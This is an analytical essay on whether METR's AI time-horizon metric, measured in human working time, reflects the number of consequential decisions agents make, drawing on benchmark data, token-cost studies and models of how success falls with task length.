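# Does task length in human working time measure how many decisions a language agent faces?

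## What do task length and decision depth mean?

The time horizon measures the ability of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length is measured in human working time, so a four-hour task is one that takes a skilled person about four hours. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) developed the measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

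Such growth may reflect growth in autonomy, meaning how much an agent does and decides without a person directing, checking or correcting it. Whether it does depends on what human time measures for an agent, which works in steps rather than human minutes. One step may do what would take a person an hour of typing, and another may be a short command that determines whether the whole task succeeds. Another measure of a task would be its decision depth, the number of consequential decisions that the agent must make correctly one after another, each depending on earlier ones. A decision is consequential if choosing differently would noticeably change the chance that the task succeeds.

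### How a language agent acts

A language agent consists of a large language model and a harness. The model reads text and writes it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The harness, which METR calls a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and records its state. The two run in a loop. In each pass, called an agent step, the harness presents the task and the record so far, the model reasons in writing and chooses an action such as a command or an edit to a file, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

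Agents take surprisingly few actions on long tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein estimated something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, within a limit of about 8 million tokens. If an agent finishes an eight-hour task in 50 actions, each one covers an average of nearly ten minutes of human work, which would take a person many smaller actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization keeps its current measurements, gives the main reason. Agents often write code in one shot where a person would write it piece by piece, and they need to look up fewer things.

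A person who spends an hour writing a script runs it several times and changes course when something looks wrong. An agent that writes the whole file in one step can test it only afterward. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents, treats each complete output of the model as a single "macro action" because the model has no contact with its environment between the first token and the last. One can also count the small choices inside the file. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) defines an agent's "effective action horizon" as the total number of tokens it generates, which makes one file-writing step thousands of decisions long. Most of those decisions involve little choice, since tokens such as closing brackets are usually predictable from the code before them.

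Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how programs learn to act from rewards, separated decisions from elapsed time long before language agents existed. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent takes one action at each step, and all steps last equally long. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added options. An option is a course of action with a condition for starting (there is a door), a rule for acting while it runs (reach, grasp, turn the knob) and a condition for stopping (the door is open). The agent chooses again only when the option ends, so its sequence of choices forms a semi-Markov decision process. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes the time between two decision points in such a process as a random variable. An hour may therefore contain one decision or fifty. The count also depends on the level of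 description. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a traveler who decides whether to make a journey, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, and so on down to the muscles that lift the telephone receiver.

Language agents have the same freedom, which makes step count an unreliable measure of a task. Most agents issue one action per round. In *Act More, Decide Less*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to issue a sequence of actions and to choose its length each time. A program then executed the sequence without calling the model again, unless it reached an invalid action. In two text-based simulations, of a household and a science laboratory, the trained agents needed between 7.4% and 78.9% fewer decision rounds than the strongest rival methods, and they had higher success rates. Since the tasks were the same, step count depends on the agent and its setup as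 well as on the task, whereas human time at least stays fixed when someone changes the harness.

### How METR builds a time horizon

The idea of grading AI by human time is older than METR's measure. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Richard Ngo (2023) proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would recognize objects in images, a one-hour AGI would do problem sets and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would found a startup or write an operating system.

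One commenter immediately objected that summarizing a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, can each take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought the research was beyond language models altogether, because what the person does during the month matters so much. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected the times to be closer together than people would otherwise guess. They were disagreeing about whether duration captures what makes a task hard.

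To measure task length, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

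To time people on the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them the same working environment as the agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Rein told AXRP that completion times spread out roughly logarithmically, and that METR did not want a few very slow people to dominate the estimate.

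The mean excludes failed attempts. Rein defended this by arguing that a success is solid evidence that someone can do the task in that time, while a failure may only mean that METR picked a person who had never used the necessary tool, or that the person got bored. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

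Some task lengths are expert estimates rather than measured times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the enlarged suite of 228 tasks that METR now uses, typically with about four human attempts per task. METR used expert estimates for 29% of the tasks (about 66) because it had no usable timing for them, for example when too few people succeeded.

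Human working time also depends on who does the task. When METR tried its method on a small set of repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers to make the same repairs. The maintainers already knew more, so much of the contractors' time presumably went into finding things out. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone familiar with the project.

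The agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each (about eight runs per task in the original study, six now). Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance, and a run that falls just short counts the same as one that went wrong in the first minute. The last step is to fit a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the task's human time:

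$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the strongest in the original study. These two horizons determine the slope, β. An 80% success rate requires σ(x) = 0.8, so x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The horizons differ by ln(59/15) ≈ 1.37 in log time, so β is very close to 1. With β = 1, the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t), which gives 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%, for a four-hour task.

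The formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Much of the suite is also too easy for newer models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, and it now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

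A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than human time must separate the tasks it always passes from those it always fails. Decision depth and missing knowledge are two candidates, but the horizon alone is not enough to distinguish them.

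### A constructed example

Two invented tasks show how the possible measures differ. All the numbers are invented too, but the step counts fall within the range that Rein gave.

The first task is a database migration. An online shop stores a customer's phone number with every order, so one person's number may appear forty times in several versions. The job is to move the numbers into a new table with one row per customer, change the shop's software to use that table, and delete the old column, all while the shop stays open. A person needs four hours: 50 minutes to read the existing code, 25 to plan, an hour to write the migration script, an hour to test it on a copy, and 45 minutes to run it, check the result and delete the column. An agent needs 30 steps, and it writes the script that takes the person an hour in a single coarse step.

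Five choices matter in the migration:

- how to recognize that two orders come from the same customer
- which number to keep when a customer's orders disagree
- whether the software should write to both the old and the new place during the changeover, so that orders placed in the meantime are not lost
- what check would prove that the new table is right
- when to delete the old column.

The matching rule determines which numbers conflict, the right check depends on how the agent resolved those conflicts, and deletion is safe only after a good check. This chain is four decisions long. Writing to both places doesn't depend on the matching rule, so it adds a decision but no depth. The deletion is irreversible, meaning the agent cannot undo its effects, because this shop keeps no backup. With a backup, the same command would be harmless, and the task would still take about four hours.

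The second task is to port a 3,000-line billing program from one programming language to another, with a set of tests already in place. A person needs six hours, much of it spent typing and looking up equivalents. An agent does it in 14 steps, rewriting whole files at a time and running the tests. Its two consequential decisions are how to represent amounts of money and how to handle dates. Neither depends on the other, so the decision depth is one. Version control keeps every earlier state of the files, so the agent can undo anything it does.

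| Count | Migration | Port | Longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 4 hours | 6 hours | Port |
| Agent steps | 30 | 14 | Migration |
| Tokens generated | 120,000 | 200,000 | Port |
| Consequential decisions | 5 | 2 | Migration |
| Irreversible actions | 1 | 0 | Migration |

The port is the longer task by human time and by tokens, and the migration is longer by the other three counts. This ranking could change if someone trained the agent to bundle routine commands, as Yang and colleagues did. The agent might then finish the migration in 12 steps, fewer than the 14 that an ordinary agent takes for the port, but the migration would still involve five decisions. The decision count is the least certain figure in the table. Human time can be measured with a stopwatch, and the harness logs steps and tokens, but counting decisions requires imagining what would have happened otherwise, and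 another engineer might list four or seven.

Counting decisions is also different from counting error opportunities, the points at which a mistake could enter. All 30 steps of the migration are error opportunities. If the agent misspells a column name, the database returns an error message and the agent corrects the name in the next step. Noticing an error and removing its effects before the task ends is called recovery. A bad matching rule produces no error message. It might merge two people who share a family email address, and a check that only looks for customers without a phone number would miss the mistake. Once the old column is deleted, the information needed to separate them is lost.

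Real tasks differ in the same way. One of METR's hard tasks asks for two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm. Rein described it as more "expertise-heavy" than "serial action-heavy". An agent that knows the right published attack and how to adapt it has most of the answer. The typical long task, as METR describes it, is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

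### Two readings of human time

Human working time can be read as a scale of difficulty. METR officially takes this view, describing the horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task" and warning against taking it as the time for which an agent can work alone. Nguyen and Fithian similarly treat human time as an outside scale that lets people express an AI's ability in familiar units. This reading requires only that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, for whatever reason. If a horizon grows from one hour to four, the agent can now do harder tasks, but this doesn't show how many decisions it gets right in a row.

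On the other reading, human time is a count, or a stand-in for a count, of what the agent must get right. Rein told AXRP that one intuition behind the measure is "the number of actions that are required to complete this task", while calling that number very difficult to pin down in practice. METR's rule about what qualifies as a task leans the same way. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, in METR's view, because many people could work on them in parallel. Length in this sense requires that later work depend on earlier work, which is much of what decision depth means. (The port qualifies as one task by this rule, because its files call one another.)

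The count reading makes stronger predictions. Agent steps, or at least decisions, should grow roughly in proportion to human time. If each unit of work carries the same risk of failure, the success rate should also halve each time task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life. And an agent should be about equally likely to fail two tasks that take humans the same time, wherever the difficult choices lie.

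The invented tasks show that task length and decision depth can lead to different predictions. METR's formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a 20% chance of completing the four-hour migration and about a 14% chance of completing the six-hour port. An engineer who counted consequential decisions would expect the model to be more likely to complete the port.

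## Do tasks that take people longer take agents more steps?

Tasks that take people longer do take agents more steps on average, but the number of steps per human hour varies greatly. Rein estimates that an agent takes at most about 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, or around six per human hour if the task takes eight hours. Claude Opus 4.7 took roughly 200 steps per human hour on the XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 desktop tasks in ordinary applications. Much of the gap depends on which parts of a person's working time the agent can shorten.

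### Where a person's time goes

A person spends the hours of a task reading, typing, looking things up, waiting, repeating, searching and deciding. An agent saves most on typing and looking things up. Reading takes few steps but many tokens. An agent can open a long file in one step, but the harness usually sends the whole record back to the model at every later step, so the model reads the file again each time. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 repairs to real software and found that the tokens the models read, rather than the ones they wrote, drove the cost.

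If a program takes an hour to run, a person has to wait an hour, but an agent may need only one step. But if a web page loads slowly, the agent has to keep checking the screen to see whether it has loaded. Waiting made up 13.9% of all actions in *OSWORLD 2.0*. An agent can rename 5,000 files with ten lines of code, but to answer 5,000 customer complaints it has to read each one. When an agent searches for a bug or a security flaw, it has to see the result of one attempt before it chooses the next, so the number of steps depends on how soon it tries the right thing.

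Deciding is the part of a task closest to decision depth, and human time carries some information about it. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured how long people thought before each move in over 12 million games. Players thought longer in positions where more thinking was worth more, and the pattern was stronger among better players. A long pause by an expert therefore suggests that the choice matters. But a task's human time is a total that counts ten minutes of hard thought the same as ten minutes of typing.

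Models also write more before answering when a problem takes people longer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. Problems that took people longer took the models more tokens, and so did types of problem that took people longer. Of the seven types, arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming colored grids took the most of both. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations between human time and token count ranging from 0.34 to 0.89 on the seven tasks.

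A model writes each token after reading the ones before it, so the number of reasoning tokens roughly measures serial computation, or work that has to happen in order. The experiment suggests that human thinking time and serial computation rise together on short puzzles, but it doesn't give a fixed number of tokens per human minute. The relationship was less consistent in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used tasks about invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write more on items that took people longer, but not consistently across experiments, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no such pattern. Token counts are also a crude measure of effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) finds that a model's effort setting did not change how closely its reasoning length followed human time, and suggests that the depth of processing behind each token may be a better measure. None of these tasks involved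 hours of work with tools, where a model can also run a test instead of thinking for longer.

### Five ways for a task to be long

Two tasks with the same human time can demand very different things from an agent, depending on why they take people so long.

| Reason for the length | Example | Agent steps | Decision depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Porting the 3,000-line billing program | Few, because the agent writes whole files | Low |
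| Missing knowledge | Breaking a modified hashing algorithm with a published attack | Few if the model knows the attack, otherwise many | Low |
| Repetition | Keeping a vending machine stocked for months | Many, because each round needs a fresh look | Low |
| Search | Finding the one exploitable flaw in a large website | Depends on how soon the agent tries the right thing | Usually low, because a failed attempt costs only time |
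| Dependence between decisions | Moving the shop's phone numbers to a new table | Moderate | High |

Most real tasks mix decisions with work that takes time but requires few decisions. METR's outside contractors took much longer than its own maintainers to make the same repairs, though both groups presumably faced similar choices. An agent that can read the whole codebase in a few steps might avoid many of those extra hours without being any better at the choices.

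Running a simulated vending machine is the clearest case of a task made long by repetition. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and charged them $2 a day to run the machine. The agents had to email wholesalers, order stock, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, or about 12,500 per message. Much of that was presumably repeated history, since the model received up to 30,000 tokens of it each time. Petersson's 2026 talk, also titled *Vending-Bench*, lists the benchmark's sequel at 2,000 turns too and no other benchmark above 175.

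One person doing the same task with the same tools completed 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, a person would need about nine hours to match an average run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 124 days. That is close to the length of METR's eight-hour tasks. Even if half of the 2,000 messages were replies from the simulation, the vending machine task took about twenty times as many actions as Rein's upper estimate for METR's tasks.

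Few of those actions involve much of a decision. Backlund and Petersson describe each sub-task as very simple, and most mistakes are easy to correct. If the agent sets the price of a drink too high on Monday, it loses some sales and can lower the price on Tuesday. Still, every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its orders had arrived before they had, so there was nothing to put in the machine. It concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. The decision to restock was simple, but the model had lost track of whether the stock had arrived. Across 2,000 messages, a model has many chances to make this kind of error, even where decision depth is low.

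The depth also depends on what counts as success. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's choices affect stock and cash long afterward, so the days of a business are not independent. Andon Labs, the developer of Vending-Bench 2, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. The best models have earned a small fraction of that. Staying solvent takes hundreds of routine decisions, but a score near $63,000 probably depends on a few good ones, such as which suppliers to use and how hard to bargain with them.

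### The fewest tokens that a task needs

*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), contains the broadest comparison of human time with agents' effort. It covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 AISI cybersecurity tasks, called capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The analysis plots each task's human time against the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using data from 20 models on the software tasks and 11 on the cybersecurity tasks. Taking the minimum leaves out most of the unproductive steps agents take when they struggle, so the result is closer to what the task itself requires.

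Tokens rose with human time in both sets of tasks. The relationship is a power law, meaning that tokens grow as human time raised to some power, and AISI put that power at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about five times. (AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted power, so they are best taken loosely.)

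AISI calls the variation around the trend significant and human time an imperfect proxy for difficulty. It also warns that "this floor may move" as models improve, or in fields where agents can compress the work more easily. The floor can fall further for some kinds of work than for others. An agent building a program has to write it out, but a math problem whose answer is a single number could in principle be solved in one token.

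There is some evidence that each task has its own token requirement. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that when agents repeat the same task, the number of tokens before success varies little on a logarithmic scale. The requirement has also been slow to fall. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared successive models on six benchmarks. On four of them, newer models wrote fewer tokens on tasks they could solve. On the other two, which test advanced math and expert knowledge, there was no clear change. Newer models improved more consistently by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

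The slope of AISI's trend may be partly an effect of the method. Nearly every model can solve a one-minute task, so the shortest successful run is chosen from a great many. Only a few recent models can solve a ten-hour task, and the shortest of a few runs will usually be further above the true minimum than the shortest of many. The measured minimum would therefore rise faster with task length than the work required does.

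A token count can also grow much faster than a step count. Suppose that each step adds k tokens to the record and that the harness sends the whole record back every time. Over n steps, the model reads

$$k(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, a 10-step run reads 110,000 tokens and a 40-step run reads 1.64 million, so four times the steps cost about fifteen times the tokens. AISI's token budgets include what the model reads. If its plotted counts do too, and the record grows in this way, then tokens could rise in proportion to human time while steps rose only with its square root. A task that took people four times as long would take the agent twice as many steps. Harnesses that summarize or cut the record weaken this effect, but a straight line between tokens and human time still wouldn't show that steps, let alone decisions, grow in proportion.

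### How a larger token budget lengthens the horizon

If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that could have finished one counts as having failed. The Last Ones, an AISI test, simulates a network attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit of less than 30 million tokens.

AISI estimated time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at different token budgets, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The tasks' human times were the same at every budget. The horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, and another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Over the past year, horizons also grew around 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

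A token budget 20 times larger made the agents' horizon about seven times longer. If tokens had been the only limit, and the tokens needed grew in proportion to human time, the horizon would have grown about 20 times, from 2 hours to 40. Something else must also have stopped the agents on the longer tasks, possibly missing knowledge, a wrong choice early on, or an accumulation of small mistakes.

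A larger token budget helps much more on some kinds of work than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, from about 16 million tokens to 30 million and gained only 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. METR argues that a score at one level of spending is not a satisfactory metric if performance is still rising with spending.

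More tokens can also allow an agent more attempts. In the cybersecurity tests, McFadyen and colleagues told the agents whether they had succeeded and let them continue if they hadn't. A wrong answer therefore only used up tokens, so some of the longer horizon comes from a better chance of recovering from mistakes rather than a longer run of correct decisions. In a company, usually no one tells an agent that its answer is wrong.

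### Desktop work

Tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* take people about 48 times as long as tasks in the original OSWorld, an earlier test of the same kind, but agents take only about 11 times as many steps. One of the new tasks is to file an expense claim by combining receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and an email that arrives partway through changes what the claim should contain. Two annotators timed each task to estimate how long a skilled user would need. The median was about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task, while agents average about 30 on the original. The comparison is rough because the agents and their settings also changed.

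Within the new benchmark, tasks that take people longer also took agents more steps. The researchers averaged each task's step count across five models. The average was 150 or fewer for 20.8% of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes, and for none of the tasks that take over two hours. The share averaging between 301 and 450 steps rose from 18.9% in the shorter group to 42.9% in the longer one. The true increase could be larger, since every run had to stop at 500 steps.

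Outcomes followed human time less closely. The researchers called a task hard for agents if the five models scored below 0.3 on average, with credit for partial progress, and easy if they scored above 0.7.

| Human time | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for agents. Some of these tasks require timing or perception that people hardly notice using. In one booking task, a pop-up window drifts around the screen. A person can close it in almost no extra time, but an agent takes a screenshot, thinks, and then clicks where the close button used to be, so it can fail the task.

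Human time still helped predict whether agents would finish the whole task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any task that takes people longer than 163 minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that the time-horizon trends from software work carry over only partly to general computer use. That conclusion seems fair, although the cutoffs for "hard" and "easy" are arbitrary and the shortest group is small, since about 70% of the tasks take people more than an hour.

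As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, bundling actions changed the step count. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.8 make several tool calls in one step, its average number of steps fell by almost half, from 190.5 to 103, while its average number of individual tool calls rose to two and a half times as many, from 190.5 to 481.8. The tasks and their human times were the same, and the share of tasks completed rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.6%.

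### Steps required and steps taken

An agent that struggles takes more steps than the task requires. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. The survey distinguishes this property of the task from METR's time horizon, which describes the agent.

For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two graduate students worked out by hand the shortest path they could find for each of the 369 tasks in the original OSWorld, checked each other's work, and confirmed that the paths succeeded. *OSWorld-Human* reports that even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. That range probably overstates the extra steps, because it comes from dividing the leading agent's success rate by an efficiency score that also penalizes steps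 spent on failed tasks. *UI-CUBE* (2025) counted steps directly and found that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

Agents spend many of the extra steps in loops. In the study by Abhyankar and colleagues, one agent took 100 steps trying to make Bing the default search engine in a browser, and failed. It identified the right setting but kept clicking on the wrong part of the screen, wasting 72 steps in ten loops. Newer agents may click more accurately, but the example shows that a task with almost no decision depth can produce a very long run.

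Bai and colleagues found the same problem in software work. They ran each model four times on each of 500 repairs, for which experienced developers had estimated the human time. The rank correlation between these estimates and the tokens used was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. Token use could differ by a factor of 30 between runs on the same repair, although the highest of a model's four totals was typically about twice the lowest. The runs that used more tokens contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, and they were hardly more successful than the runs that used fewer.

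This weak correlation is compatible with AISI's clear trend. AISI's tasks cover a far wider range of human times, and AISI kept only the most efficient successful run for each task. Bai and colleagues averaged over all runs, including failures, on tasks that mostly take people a few minutes to a few hours. Over a narrow range, differences between models and between runs can easily hide the effect of task length.

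Failure also lengthens runs. There were 230 repairs that every model solved and 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved repairs than on the solved ones, while Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about two million more. Agents often can't tell that they are stuck, so they keep going. If failed runs have more steps than successful ones, the extra steps may not have caused the failures, because an agent that makes a fatal mistake early may then spend a hundred steps trying to fix it.

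Counting only required steps removes the detours, but the minimum still depends on what a single step may contain. Abhyankar and colleagues counted each shortest path twice, once with every click and keystroke as a step, and once with all the actions a user could take from the same view of the screen grouped into one step. Spreadsheet tasks needed 13.2 steps on average by the first count and 4.5 by the second, although the tasks and the choices they involve were the same.

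## If every step can fail, how fast should success fall with length?

The simplest model of a long task treats it as a chain of n steps that all have to go right. Suppose each step fails with probability q, whatever happened before it. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − q, through two with probability (1 − q)², and through the whole task with probability

$$P = (1-q)^n$$

To find the longest chain that an agent completes at a target success rate s, set P equal to s and solve for n:

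$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{q}$$

The approximation works when q is small.

| Failure rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time scores almost perfectly on a test of single steps, but it fails more often than not on a chain of 69. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on that test, but lets it complete chains about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this to explain how time horizons could keep doubling while scores on short tests hardly moved. Each doubling requires only that the failure rate halve, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, so the gains on short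 tests keep shrinking.

Yann LeCun (2024) drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He took q to be the chance that any one token leads outside the set of correct answers, and concluded that language models of the current kind "are doomed" without a major redesign. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made a more careful version of the argument for tasks such as multiplying large numbers and solving logic puzzles. If each application of a rule has some fixed chance of error, and a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer, the chance of failure approaches certainty exponentially as the problem grows.

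The algebra is correct, but it doesn't determine how large q is or what counts as a step. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, the formula gives a failure rate of 7 in a million per token. A rate that low is plausible only if most poorly chosen tokens do no lasting harm. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the formula assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. All three assumptions can be tested, and the last two don't hold in most of the data on agents.

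### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, moved the idea from steps to human time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human working time, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the task. Success then falls with task length t in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

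$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

H is the half-life, which equals the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

In this model, the 50% horizon H also determines the horizon at every other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of H log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32H, and setting it to 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of about 0.0145H. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. Ord considered 19 minutes close enough to METR's figure of 15 minutes, given the noise in the data.

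Ord explained the pattern by proposing that a task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The subtasks don't have to be equal in length. In this model, an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is treated as one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. This makes the model easy to use, but it also means the model can't be used to infer how many subtasks there are.

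The evidence was informal. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. People didn't follow the exponential pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would put them well below 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

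The web version, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that for a curve of any shape, the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor if and only if an improvement divides the hazard rate by that factor throughout a task. METR had found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, so progress seems to have lowered the hazard rate by about the same factor throughout, at least in the range those two horizons cover.

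### Hazard rates that seem to decline

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon H, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^{\kappa}}$$

The shape parameter κ (kappa) determines whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, as in the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the rate falls. With κ = 0.6, for example, it is 24% lower at two hours than at one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models.

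Ord conceded the point within two weeks in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. "Contrary to my earlier hypothesis," the post begins, agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. Ord noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The lower κ for people would mean that a person does better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

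The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the middle. Here are three curves that all give a 50% horizon of one hour:

| | Half-life model | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

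The last two curves predict nearly the same success rates on long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. In Hamilton's fits, the factor was about twenty. Ord reports that METR's formula fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he finds the Weibull more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence. This uncertainty matters because much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

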